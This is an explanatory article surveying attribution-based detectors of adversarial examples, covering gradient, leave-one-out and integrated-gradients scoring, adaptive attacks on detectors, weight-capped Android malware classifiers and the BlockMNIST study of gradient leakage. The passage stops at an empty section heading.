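# Can detectors based on feature attribution withstand attackers who manipulate input features?

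## How importance scores are used to detect tampered inputs

Attribution-based detection is a family of defences for classifiers, the machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs, emails or phone apps into categories. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an input by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Feature attribution may help catch such changes. It scores each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a permission that an app requests) by how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers developed these importance scores to explain the decisions of models whose workings are hard to interpret. Since at least 2018, some have also used them for security, reasoning that a tampered input gets its false label in an unusual way, so its scores will look abnormal. This reasoning is weakest when an attacker changes many features together, or knows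 about the detector and plans around it.

### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. In a neural network, the last layer produces raw scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that sum to 1. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the prediction wrong. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do. According to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two research groups independently worked out in 2013 how to produce such inputs for neural networks by optimisation.

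The change has to stay small, or a person would notice it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures of size. L0 counts the features that differ, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. Each limit permits a different kind of group tampering, in which the attacker alters several features so that together they support a false label or hide the true one. Under an L0 limit, the attacker can completely repaint a small area, much as a printed sticker would. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel in the image, but only slightly. For malware, the constraint is instead that the altered program must still run and do its damage.

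Tiny changes to the input are enough to mislead a model because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this for a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. If each of n features shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the sum grows by about 3, although no number changes by more than 0.01 and no single pixel accounts for the false label.

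Three attacks recur in tests of detectors:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method), from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, moves every feature one step in the direction that raises the model's loss L, its measure of error: x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).
- PGD (projected gradient descent), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, repeats smaller steps of that kind and pulls the result back inside the size limit after each one.
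- C&W, from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, searches for a small change that produces the wrong label, with a setting for how confident the wrong prediction should be.

Even FGSM, a crude one-step attack, drove the error rate of a simple, undefended classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%, using ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving detectors from one network to another, notes that FGSM and PGD remain in wide use.

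Whether a detector withstands an attack can depend on how much the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector, one with limited knowledge knows how the defender trained it but has no copy, and one with perfect knowledge also has its parameters. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to fool the model and pass the detector. Carlini and Wagner tried ten published detectors and defeated them all.

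One of the ten detectors was a second network trained to separate altered digits from clean ones. It caught 98% of C&W examples when the attack was not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into a single function with one extra label, "adversarial", and ran the same attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, with an average L2 distance from the original image of 2.31, compared with 2.05 when there was no detector. This shows that a high detection rate is weak evidence of robustness if the attacker in the test was not trying to avoid detection. None of the ten detectors used importance scores, so the result leaves open whether scores are harder to forge.

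### Three ways to score a feature

Write f(x) for the model's output for the label it predicts, and xᵢ for feature i. The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly:

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient with respect to every input feature. Practitioners often take the absolute value of each gradient, which discards whether the feature is evidence for or against the label.

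Leave-one-out (LOO) deletes a feature, in practice by setting it to a reference value such as 0, and measures the fall in the predicted class's probability:

LOOᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0)

Deletion methods come closer to measuring what most people mean by "how much did that feature matter", but they take one extra run of the model per feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) mention in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that these methods can take hours on a single image.

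Integrated gradients (IG) came from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

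Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations along the line approximate the integral well enough. The IG scores of all features sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs on the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, does not generally hold for gradients or LOO. Several proofs single out IG as the only method that satisfies a given set of axioms including completeness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy, cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the averaging path in advance.

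### A two-feature model where the scores disagree

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a small network whose output amounts to

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Either feature alone can raise the output to its maximum of 1, just as either of two words can be enough to mark an email as spam. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

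The gradient is 0 for both features because their sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1, so a slight change in either leaves the output at 1. LOO also gives 0 for both, since deleting either feature leaves a sum of 1, which still reaches the ceiling. For IG, the point at position α on the line is (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each feature is therefore 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5. Each feature changes by 1 along the line, so each scores 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, because deleting both features lowers the output from 1 to 0.

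Two of the three methods therefore give a score of zero to a pair of features that accounts for the entire prediction. This happens because of redundancy, where several features, or groups of features, are each sufficient for the same label. An attacker can create redundancy deliberately by planting two cues that are each sufficient.

IG avoids the zeros but does not reveal the redundancy. The table compares the model with two others that also output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1).

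| Model | Gradient at (1, 1) | LOO | IG | Fall when both features go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂): either feature suffices | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2: each feature adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂: both features are necessary | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

The IG scores are identical in all three cases. IG can also assign a score of zero to a feature that the output depends on completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), where IG attributes the whole output to x₁ and none to x₂, even though setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

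The obvious remedy is to delete features in groups, but there are too many groups to test them all. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels and 523,776 pairs of pixels, and each pair would need its own run of the model. Larger groups are far more numerous. Researchers therefore usually delete only square patches of neighbouring pixels, which makes the importance scores depend on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the main subject of a photograph stood out only with the larger patches.

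### Three detector designs

The simplest detectors reduce an input's importance map, the full set of its scores, to a single number and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) noticed that LOO scores spread more widely for adversarial images than for clean ones, so *ML-LOO* uses their interquartile range, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles. Some detectors, such as *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024), set thresholds from clean inputs alone, so defenders don't have to guess the attack in advance.

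The choice of scoring method affects whether clean and adversarial inputs differ in a way that a detector can threshold. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) found in *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods in security, that plain gradients showed a difference in the spread of scores between clean and adversarial images, while integrated gradients (IG) did not. A scoring method that satisfies desirable axioms, as IG does, therefore does not necessarily make a good detector.

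Another design masks the important features and classifies the input again. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) rank pixels by IG, replace the top-ranked ones with the baseline value, and treat the input as suspect if the model's label changes. This check could miss a tampered input. In the two-feature model at (1, 1), masking either feature leaves the output at 1, so the input passes whether the redundancy was there from the start or the attacker added it.

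A detector can also compare the model with an altered copy of that model. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes AmI, a system for face recognition that looks for the neurons corresponding to the eyes, nose and other recognisable facial features. The copy strengthens those neurons and weakens the rest. If the model and the copy identify different people, AmI flags the image. Attribution here concerns internal neurons more than pixels, but the idea is the same. If an image has not been tampered with, its label should not change when the model relies more on the evidence a person would use.

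### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the defender. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose four clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial ones score 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the four adversarial inputs and no clean ones, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0%. A threshold of 0.4 raises the TPR to 75% and the FPR to 25%. A threshold just below 0.25 catches all four adversarial inputs but raises the FPR to 50%.

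The AUC summarizes this trade-off without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the adversarial input has the higher score in 13 of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.81. Published AUCs are often much higher. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.9993 on PGD attacks for a detector designed for networks of connected devices. The detector uses SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect across many combinations of the other features.

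A detector with a high TPR can still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are usually rare. Tao and colleagues reported a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 9.91% for AmI. If 100 of every 10,000 images were adversarial, a detector with those rates would catch 94 of them and also flag about 981 clean images, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. All these measures also depend on which attacks the tester ran. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, later reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% using untargeted attacks that took no account of the defence.

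### What has to be true for detection to work

Attribution-based detectors rely on three assumptions, in different combinations. One is that correct labels depend on many features and wrong labels on few. Jha and colleagues' central hypothesis is that a small number of high-scoring features drives the wrong decision, so masking those features reverses it, whereas a clean image has enough other evidence to keep its label. This fits a sticker that covers one corner of an image. It fits FGSM less well, because that attack changes every pixel slightly and, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, works because the small contributions add up. The assumption can also fail for clean inputs, since an input whose correct label depends on a single feature would look like an attack.

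Detectors also assume that high scores mark the features that matter. Ancona and colleagues compare methods on the same premise, that removing the top-ranked features should change the output most. This assumption fails for gradients and LOO in the two-feature model, and a controlled experiment on the BlockMNIST image set gives evidence that gradients can also mislead in trained networks. A feature can matter to the model's output or to the true label, and a score may correctly identify the features that drive the output even when those features have nothing to do with the label.

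The remaining assumption is that an attacker cannot control the label and the importance map together. Each can be attacked separately. Ordinary adversarial examples change the label, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that changed an image's map while preserving its label and appearance. A detector that uses the map gains security only if doing both at once is much harder than doing either. In *PASA*, Bhusal and colleagues argue that it at least takes more effort, because the attacker has to optimise against prediction and attribution at the same time. That extra effort deters only some attackers, and ADV2 already attacks a classifier and its importance map jointly. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), which offers a provable defence, uses the term "explanation-preserving attacks" for attempts to change the label without disturbing the explanation.

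## Android malware detection with evidence spread over many features

If attackers can forge a label because it depends on a few features, one remedy is to train the classifier to rely on many. This may be enough for malware, because attackers then have to change more of an app, and changing too much risks breaking it. The defence shapes a model's importance scores during training, whereas the detectors described above inspect scores afterwards. Many of the models are also linear, so researchers can calculate exactly what an attacker has to do.

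### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treat training as a game. One player chooses the classifier's weights w. The other then deletes K features from each training example, setting them to 0 and choosing whichever deletions do the most damage. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of its score w·x. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, uses the loss max(0, 1 − y w·x), which is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. The game replaces this with the loss after the worst deletion:

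minimise over w: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over deletions of K features of max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ′)

Here xᵢ′ is example i after the deletion, and C sets how heavily errors count against the penalty on large weights.

The second player can easily find the best move, which is to delete the K features with the largest contributions y·wⱼ·xⱼ towards the correct label. If those contributions add up to s, the loss becomes max(0, 1 − y w·x + s). Adding s favours weights that are spread over many features. Suppose K = 1 and two sets of weights both give a score of 10, one from contributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1 and the other from ten contributions of 1. The ordinary loss is the same for both, but the deletion reduces the first score to 4 and the second to 9. The penalty ½‖w‖² also favours even weights, but it doesn't take into account which features support the correct label on a particular example.

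Globerson and Roweis tested the method on 12 pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit. As they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels, the method's error rate rose more slowly than an ordinary SVM's. However, they deleted pixels at random, and they chose K using held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images. The result is therefore better evidence of tolerance to missing data than of resistance to an attacker. On one of their two spam collections, the method's advantage over the SVM disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

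### Capping the weights of a malware detector

Malware authors can add features as well as delete them, and adding is usually easier. Adding an unused permission or code that never runs changes an app's features but not its behavior. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) studies this threat using Drebin, an Android malware detector that examines an app without running it. Drebin records which of more than a million strings are present, including permissions, network addresses and calls to the operating system. A linear SVM then adds the weights of those strings to a constant and flags the app if the total is at least 0.

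Their alternative, Sec-SVM, trains the same kind of classifier but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound. Changing one feature moves the classifier's score by at most the absolute value of that feature's weight, so K changes move it by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is no more than K times the largest. Halving the cap on absolute weights therefore doubles the number of changes the attacker needs in the worst case, provided that the score the attacker has to overcome stays the same. In a linear model with an all-zero baseline, a present feature's importance score is its weight, so the cap also limits the importance scores.

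The dataset contained 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues trained on 30,000 apps, set aside another 30,000 for attackers who had to build their own copy of the classifier, and tested on the rest. They kept the 10,000 most informative features and set each detector to flag 1% of benign apps. The strongest attacker knew all the weights and changed the most heavily weighted features first, adding those that counted towards "benign" and removing those that counted towards "malware". Attackers could remove only features of the code, since deleting a permission could stop the app from working.

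Against this attacker, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and Sec-SVM's after fifteen. That is 7.5 times as many, which the paper rounds to about ten. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM detected slightly less of the unmodified malware.

The cap also changed the attacks. Attacks on the ordinary SVM mostly added features that are rare in malware, such as a permission to use stored credentials. Attacks on Sec-SVM tended to remove features instead, because training had given larger weights to signs of malware than to signs of a harmless app. Removing features without breaking the app is harder than adding them, so the defence may be somewhat better in practice than the count of fifteen suggests.

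Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew only the features and had a separate collection of apps. This attacker changed malware one feature at a time to make it resemble benign apps. The attack worked less well for a given number of changes, but after enough changes the malware had almost the same features as benign apps. No classifier that used only those features could then separate the two, however it weighted them.

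### Measuring how evenly a model spreads its evidence

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, asked whether importance scores could reveal which classifiers are robust, without the expense of attacking them. They measured evenness in two ways. For m features sorted by absolute score, let F(k) be the share of the total that the top k features hold. Then

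E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × [m − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(m)]

E₂ = average absolute score / largest absolute score

E₁ and E₂ both equal 1 when all scores are the same size. Scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give F values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so E₁ is about 0.47. E₂ is 2.5/6, or about 0.42.

Melis and colleagues measured robustness as the average of e^(−loss) on malware to which an attacker had added features, averaged again over different numbers of added features. They compared robustness with evenness for five classifiers, including Sec-SVM, on the Drebin apps from 2010–2012 and the newer Tesseract collection from 2014–2016. The table gives the correlation across malware samples between robustness and E₁, with E₁ computed from integrated gradients (IG) attributions.

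| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The correlation holds but varies in strength. It is weak for ridge regression on Tesseract, where it drops to 0.10 with E₂. The paper's text gives p-values below 0.01 throughout, but its table lists several of the ridge regression p-values only as below 0.1.

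Plain gradients were not useful. A linear model has the same gradient for every app, so evenness does not vary and its correlation is undefined. For the nonlinear SVM, the correlation with E₁ was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value, which removes the scores of absent features, restored a positive correlation.

Evenness also does not reflect how far an app is from the threshold, since doubling every score changes neither measure. Two of the paper's examples show that this matters. Under Sec-SVM, a malware sample from the FakeInstaller family had an E₁ of 73% and needed 31 added features to evade detection, but a sample from the Plankton family had a lower E₁ of 63% and needed 39.

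### When six features are one library

A larger problem is that the weight cap and the evenness measures both treat features as if the attacker had to change each one separately. Suppose a detector flags any app that scores above 4, and three apps each score 10.

- The first has four features with weights 6, 2, 1 and 1. Deleting the first feature leaves a score of 4, so one deletion evades the detector.
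- The second has ten features with weight 1. The attacker has to delete six of them.
- The third also has ten features with weight 1, but six of them come from the same software library. Removing that library leaves a score of 4, so the attacker again needs only one step.

The second and third apps have identical weights, identical importance scores and perfect evenness. They differ in how they were built, which the scores do not reflect.

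Similarly, Melis and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring features of the FakeInstaller sample under Sec-SVM, and five of them are components whose names begin with "com.software.application". Each accounts for 3.39% of the total score, so the evidence looks well spread, but together they account for about 17%. That is more than the 10.35% held by the top feature in the nonlinear SVM, which spreads its scores less evenly. A malware author who renamed that package could alter all five features at once. Demontis and colleagues caution that renaming is hard to automate, because the code has to change to match and some components must keep their names, but it is easier for a malware author who has the source code.

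The same thing can happen in reverse when an attacker adds features. A cap of 0.5 limits the effect of each new feature, but copying a harmless library into the app may add dozens of them.

Robustness therefore depends on how many independently controlled groups of features support the label. The deletion game can account for this by letting the second player delete K groups. If the groups don't overlap, the best move is still to delete the K groups with the largest contributions. Similarly, a defender could cap the total weight of each group. Identifying the groups is difficult, however. Some are visible in the code, but an attacker may find a way to change two apparently unrelated features together, which would make the defender's list of groups wrong.

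### Malware tests in 2025 and 2026

Capped weights are no longer the strongest defence. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the detector that won a 2025 competition on Android malware, where the other entries included Drebin and Sec-SVM. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017–2019. The organisers tested the detectors on apps from 2020–2022, allowing false alarms on at most 1% of benign apps. Attackers could change 25, 50 or 100 features, more than the fifteen that brought Sec-SVM down to 60% in the earlier study. They could also query the detector without limit and see its confidence. DeepTrust beat the next-best entry by up to 266% in relative terms.

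DeepTrust runs neural networks in sequence, and its training resembles the deletion game. At each step, an algorithm changes the features with the largest gradients, up to a limit of 75 or 100 in the winning networks, and the network learns from the altered apps. In separate tests of single networks, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues found that such training raised detection against attacks that made 25 feature changes by as much as 247% compared with ordinary training. Training against large groups of changes can also greatly weaken detection of unmodified malware, which fell below 50% with some of the most aggressive settings.

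These contests still limited attackers by the number of features they changed, even in the track where attackers modified the apps themselves, which had a limit of 100. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) also considers only changes to the list of features, which does not link six features to a single library. *REPLICANT* (2026) is closer to the real problem, with 379,680 evaluations of attacks on actual apps, but it still treats Sec-SVM as the robust version of the linear detector.

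Another approach requires no counting for attacks that only add features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on monotonicity, which means that adding a feature can never make an app look less suspicious. A linear detector is monotonic if none of its weights are negative. An attacker then gains nothing by adding a harmless library, however many features it contains. Monotonicity does not protect against an attacker who removes a suspicious library, as in the example above.

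### The argument that redundancy is the problem

In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that adversarial examples can exist only if a model's features are redundant, and they recommend reducing redundancy.

They define redundancy by splitting a model into a part T that summarises the input and a part that picks a label from the summary. A summary is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input holds about the correct label. It is minimal if it has the lowest entropy of all sufficient summaries, where entropy is roughly the average number of bits needed to record the summary. Redundancy is the entropy of T beyond that minimum, so it measures irrelevant information, which is different from having several features that each support the label. According to the theorem, if T is sufficient and adversarial examples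 exist, T is not minimal.

The theorem fails as stated because its definition of an adversarial example doesn't require the correct label to stay the same. It requires only two inputs that are close together and receive different labels, one of them drawn from ordinary data. Suppose the only inputs are 0 and 0.01, equally common, and the correct labels are "benign" for 0 and "malware" for 0.01. A classifier that reads the number and always answers correctly uses one bit, all of which it needs, so its redundancy is zero. Yet each input counts as an adversarial version of the other, because they are only 0.01 apart and get different labels. The proof wrongly assumes that giving the "adversarial" input the summary of a benign one loses no information about the label, when in this example it loses all of it.

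The general claim still fails if we require the correct label to stay the same. Suppose every ordinary input consists of nine copies of the label, which is a single bit. One classifier reads only the first copy, while another takes a majority vote. On ordinary inputs, the first copy and the vote count each carry exactly one bit, so both classifiers have zero redundancy in Wang and colleagues' sense. An attacker can fool the first by flipping one copy but has to flip five to fool the second. The measure does not reflect this difference because tampered inputs never occur in ordinary data and so add nothing to the entropy.

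There is better support for the narrower claim that attackers can exploit irrelevant inputs. Wang and colleagues took a small network that checks whether two bits are equal and connected a third, irrelevant bit to it. Of nine settings for the new connections, only the one that ignored the third bit made no mistakes. Each of the others got four or six of the eight possible inputs wrong. In larger image networks, training on more adversarial examples was associated with lower entropy in the final features. These results are not a reason to discard independent evidence for the label, since a malware detector can ignore strings unrelated to malware and still rely on many that help identify it.

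### Why adversarial training can concentrate the scores

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, present a more serious challenge to the idea that robust models spread their evidence. They found that training models on adversarial examples made importance scores more concentrated, as measured by the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few features hold most of the total. The index for IG scores rose by 0.06 in a network that classifies handwritten digits and by 0.17 in a linear spam filter, and accuracy fell by less than 1% in both cases. The spam filter used the same public collection as one of the deletion experiments by Globerson and Roweis.

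The two findings are compatible because the attackers are different. The malware attacker changes a few features completely. The attacker in Chalasani and colleagues works under an L∞ limit and changes every feature by up to ε. For a linear model, that lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so each additional weight is another opening. Their theorem shows that a training step then tends to shrink the weights of features whose link to the label is weaker than ε. Consider two models that both give a score of 5:

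| Model | Loss of score if one feature is deleted | Loss of score if every feature shifts by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature with value 1 and weight 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ten features with value 0.5 and weight 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model that spreads evidence over many features is ten times better against deletion but half as good against small shifts. This fits an earlier theoretical result, cited by Demontis and colleagues, that the best penalty on the weights depends on the kind of tampering expected. For attacks on a few features, the best penalty is one on the largest weight.

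This account has been proved only for single-layer models. In the digit network, directly penalising the sum of the absolute weights raised the Gini index by just 0.004, so something else must also be concentrating the scores in deep networks. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) found a similar effect with a different method, which looks for a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, keeps the prediction the same while the others vary within a limit. An adversarially trained digit classifier tended to need smaller sets than an ordinary one. Adversarial images often needed larger sets than clean images, which is a problem for detectors that rely on false labels depending on only a few features.

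## The BlockMNIST test of whether large gradients mark the label

Many detectors also need a model's high importance scores to fall on the features that matter, however the scores are spread. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this for the simplest score, the input gradient. They examined the assumption that features with larger gradients, ignoring the sign, are more relevant to the prediction. They found that it often fails for networks trained in the ordinary way but holds fairly well for networks trained on adversarial examples.

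### Retraining on the top or the bottom pixels

The obvious test is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the prediction changes. However, a network may fail on a mostly blank image simply because it has never seen one. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by training new networks on the altered images, a method they call DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted label's logit.
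2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract one accuracy from the other:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive result supports the assumption. A negative result means the low-scoring pixels were more useful for predicting the label. A random ranking gives zero on average. The table summarises results for four image collections. The MLPs are plain networks with two hidden layers, and the ResNets are deeper networks designed for images.

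| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive | Positive, and 10–30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP | About zero for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

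Three other network designs had DiffROAR scores of about −5, 1 and 2 points on CIFAR-10 at k = 20%, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. Ordinary gradients therefore seem closer to uninformative than to consistently ranking features in reverse order of importance.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR is uninformative when features are fully redundant. If every pixel carries the same information, the result is zero however the method ranks them. Partial redundancy can produce a negative result for a correct ranking. Suppose three pixels are copies of one another and match the label 85% of the time, while three others each match it 80% of the time and err independently. The copies rank highest when pixels are judged individually, but together they are still right only 85% of the time. A majority vote of the other three is right 89.6% of the time, so DiffROAR is −4.6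 points. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often near-copies, so the negative results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are not conclusive on their own.

### Images with a known irrelevant half

Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a set of images whose relevant pixels they knew in advance. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and this digit determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square crossed by diagonals, whatever the label. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

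Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on this task with both ordinary and adversarial training. Blanking the null block almost never changed a prediction, so the networks were relying on the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks after ordinary training and only the digit after adversarial training. The same thing happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

The proposed explanation is feature leakage, in which the gradients for one image also mark places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks then highlighted the digit but not the null block.

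Changing the scoring method did not solve the problem. Integrated gradients (IG), occlusion (which deletes small patches), and three other methods also highlighted the null block on the original BlockMNIST images.

The gradient may not be wrong, because drawing part of a digit in the null block might well change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage looks natural in hindsight, but argue that it misleads anyone who reads the map as showing the evidence in a particular image. Leakage also matters for detection, because a detector that masks high-gradient pixels would remove parts of the null block even when nobody had tampered with the image.

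### Why gradients leak

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task. An input consists of d blocks of numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1:

x = (ηg₁, …, y·u + ηgⱼ, …, ηg_d)

Here u is a fixed pattern of length 1, each g is random noise of length at most 1, and η sets the strength of the noise. The pattern appears in one block j, chosen at random from the first half of the blocks. The second half contains only noise.

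The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Earlier work showed that if training such a network converges, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, which makes its weakest correct score as large as possible for weights of a fixed size. If η is below 1/(10d), there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero size on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half.

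For example, with ten blocks of one number each, no noise and u = 1, every input has +1 or −1 in one of the first five positions and zeros elsewhere. The classifier in the proof uses only the sum of the first five numbers. If the +1 is in position 3, a small increase in position 1 changes the sum as much as the same increase in position 3, so the gradients at the two positions are equal. The gradient therefore distinguishes positions that can hold evidence from those that never do, but it doesn't show where the evidence is in this input.

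The proof assumes that training converges, and it shows that a leaking classifier exists without ruling out others with the same margin, though a real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved as predicted. The proof also covers only gradients. In the ten-number case, deletion and IG with an all-zero baseline both give the right answer. Deletion does so because setting position 3 to zero removes the evidence, while setting position 1 to zero changes nothing. These methods probably leak on BlockMNIST because the null block there is not blank.

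The same case suggests why adversarial training helps. An attacker who can shift every number by 0.35 can move the sum of five numbers by 1.75, enough to reverse its sign. A network that ignores values up to 0.35 in each position resists this attack, and its gradient is non-zero only where the evidence is. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against shifts of 0.35, its gradients picked out the correct position.

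They could not prove that this always happens, and instead relied on a conjecture about the best classifier for shifts close to 0.5. The conjecture is wrong as stated. The proposed classifier ignores values up to 1/3 and counts any larger value x as 3x − 1. It treats negative values symmetrically. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.45 against a label of +1, the true position contributes 0.65 and the other four contribute −0.35 each. The total is −0.75, so the classifier gives the wrong label. Raising the cutoff to 0.45 avoids this, and the gradient still marks only the correct position.

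### Scores that follow brightness

BlockMNIST is artificial, but a later experiment with photographs also found high scores on irrelevant pixels. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the training set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a faint watermark, so the watermark helped predict the label. In another, half of each had it, so it did not help. In a third, no image had it.

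The networks used the watermark when it was a clue to the animal. Their AUC for telling the animals apart fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with either animal. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including IG but not plain gradients, and the importance maps barely reflected this reliance on the watermark. Watermarked pixels received roughly twice the average importance, even in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue or useless in training explained at most 3%.

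Part of the reason may be that IG multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which favours bright pixels if the baseline is black. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, IG gave the watermark less importance instead of more in the networks that had seen watermarks in training. An unusual attribution map can therefore come from an unusual but harmless image, such as a photograph with a logo on it.

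A high score on an uninformative feature can be correct, though. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which the model has to recover s from x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is unrelated noise. The solution is x₁ − x₂, which gives both features weights of the same size. On its own, x₂ carries no information about s, but the model needs it to cancel the noise.

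### Evidence that people cannot see

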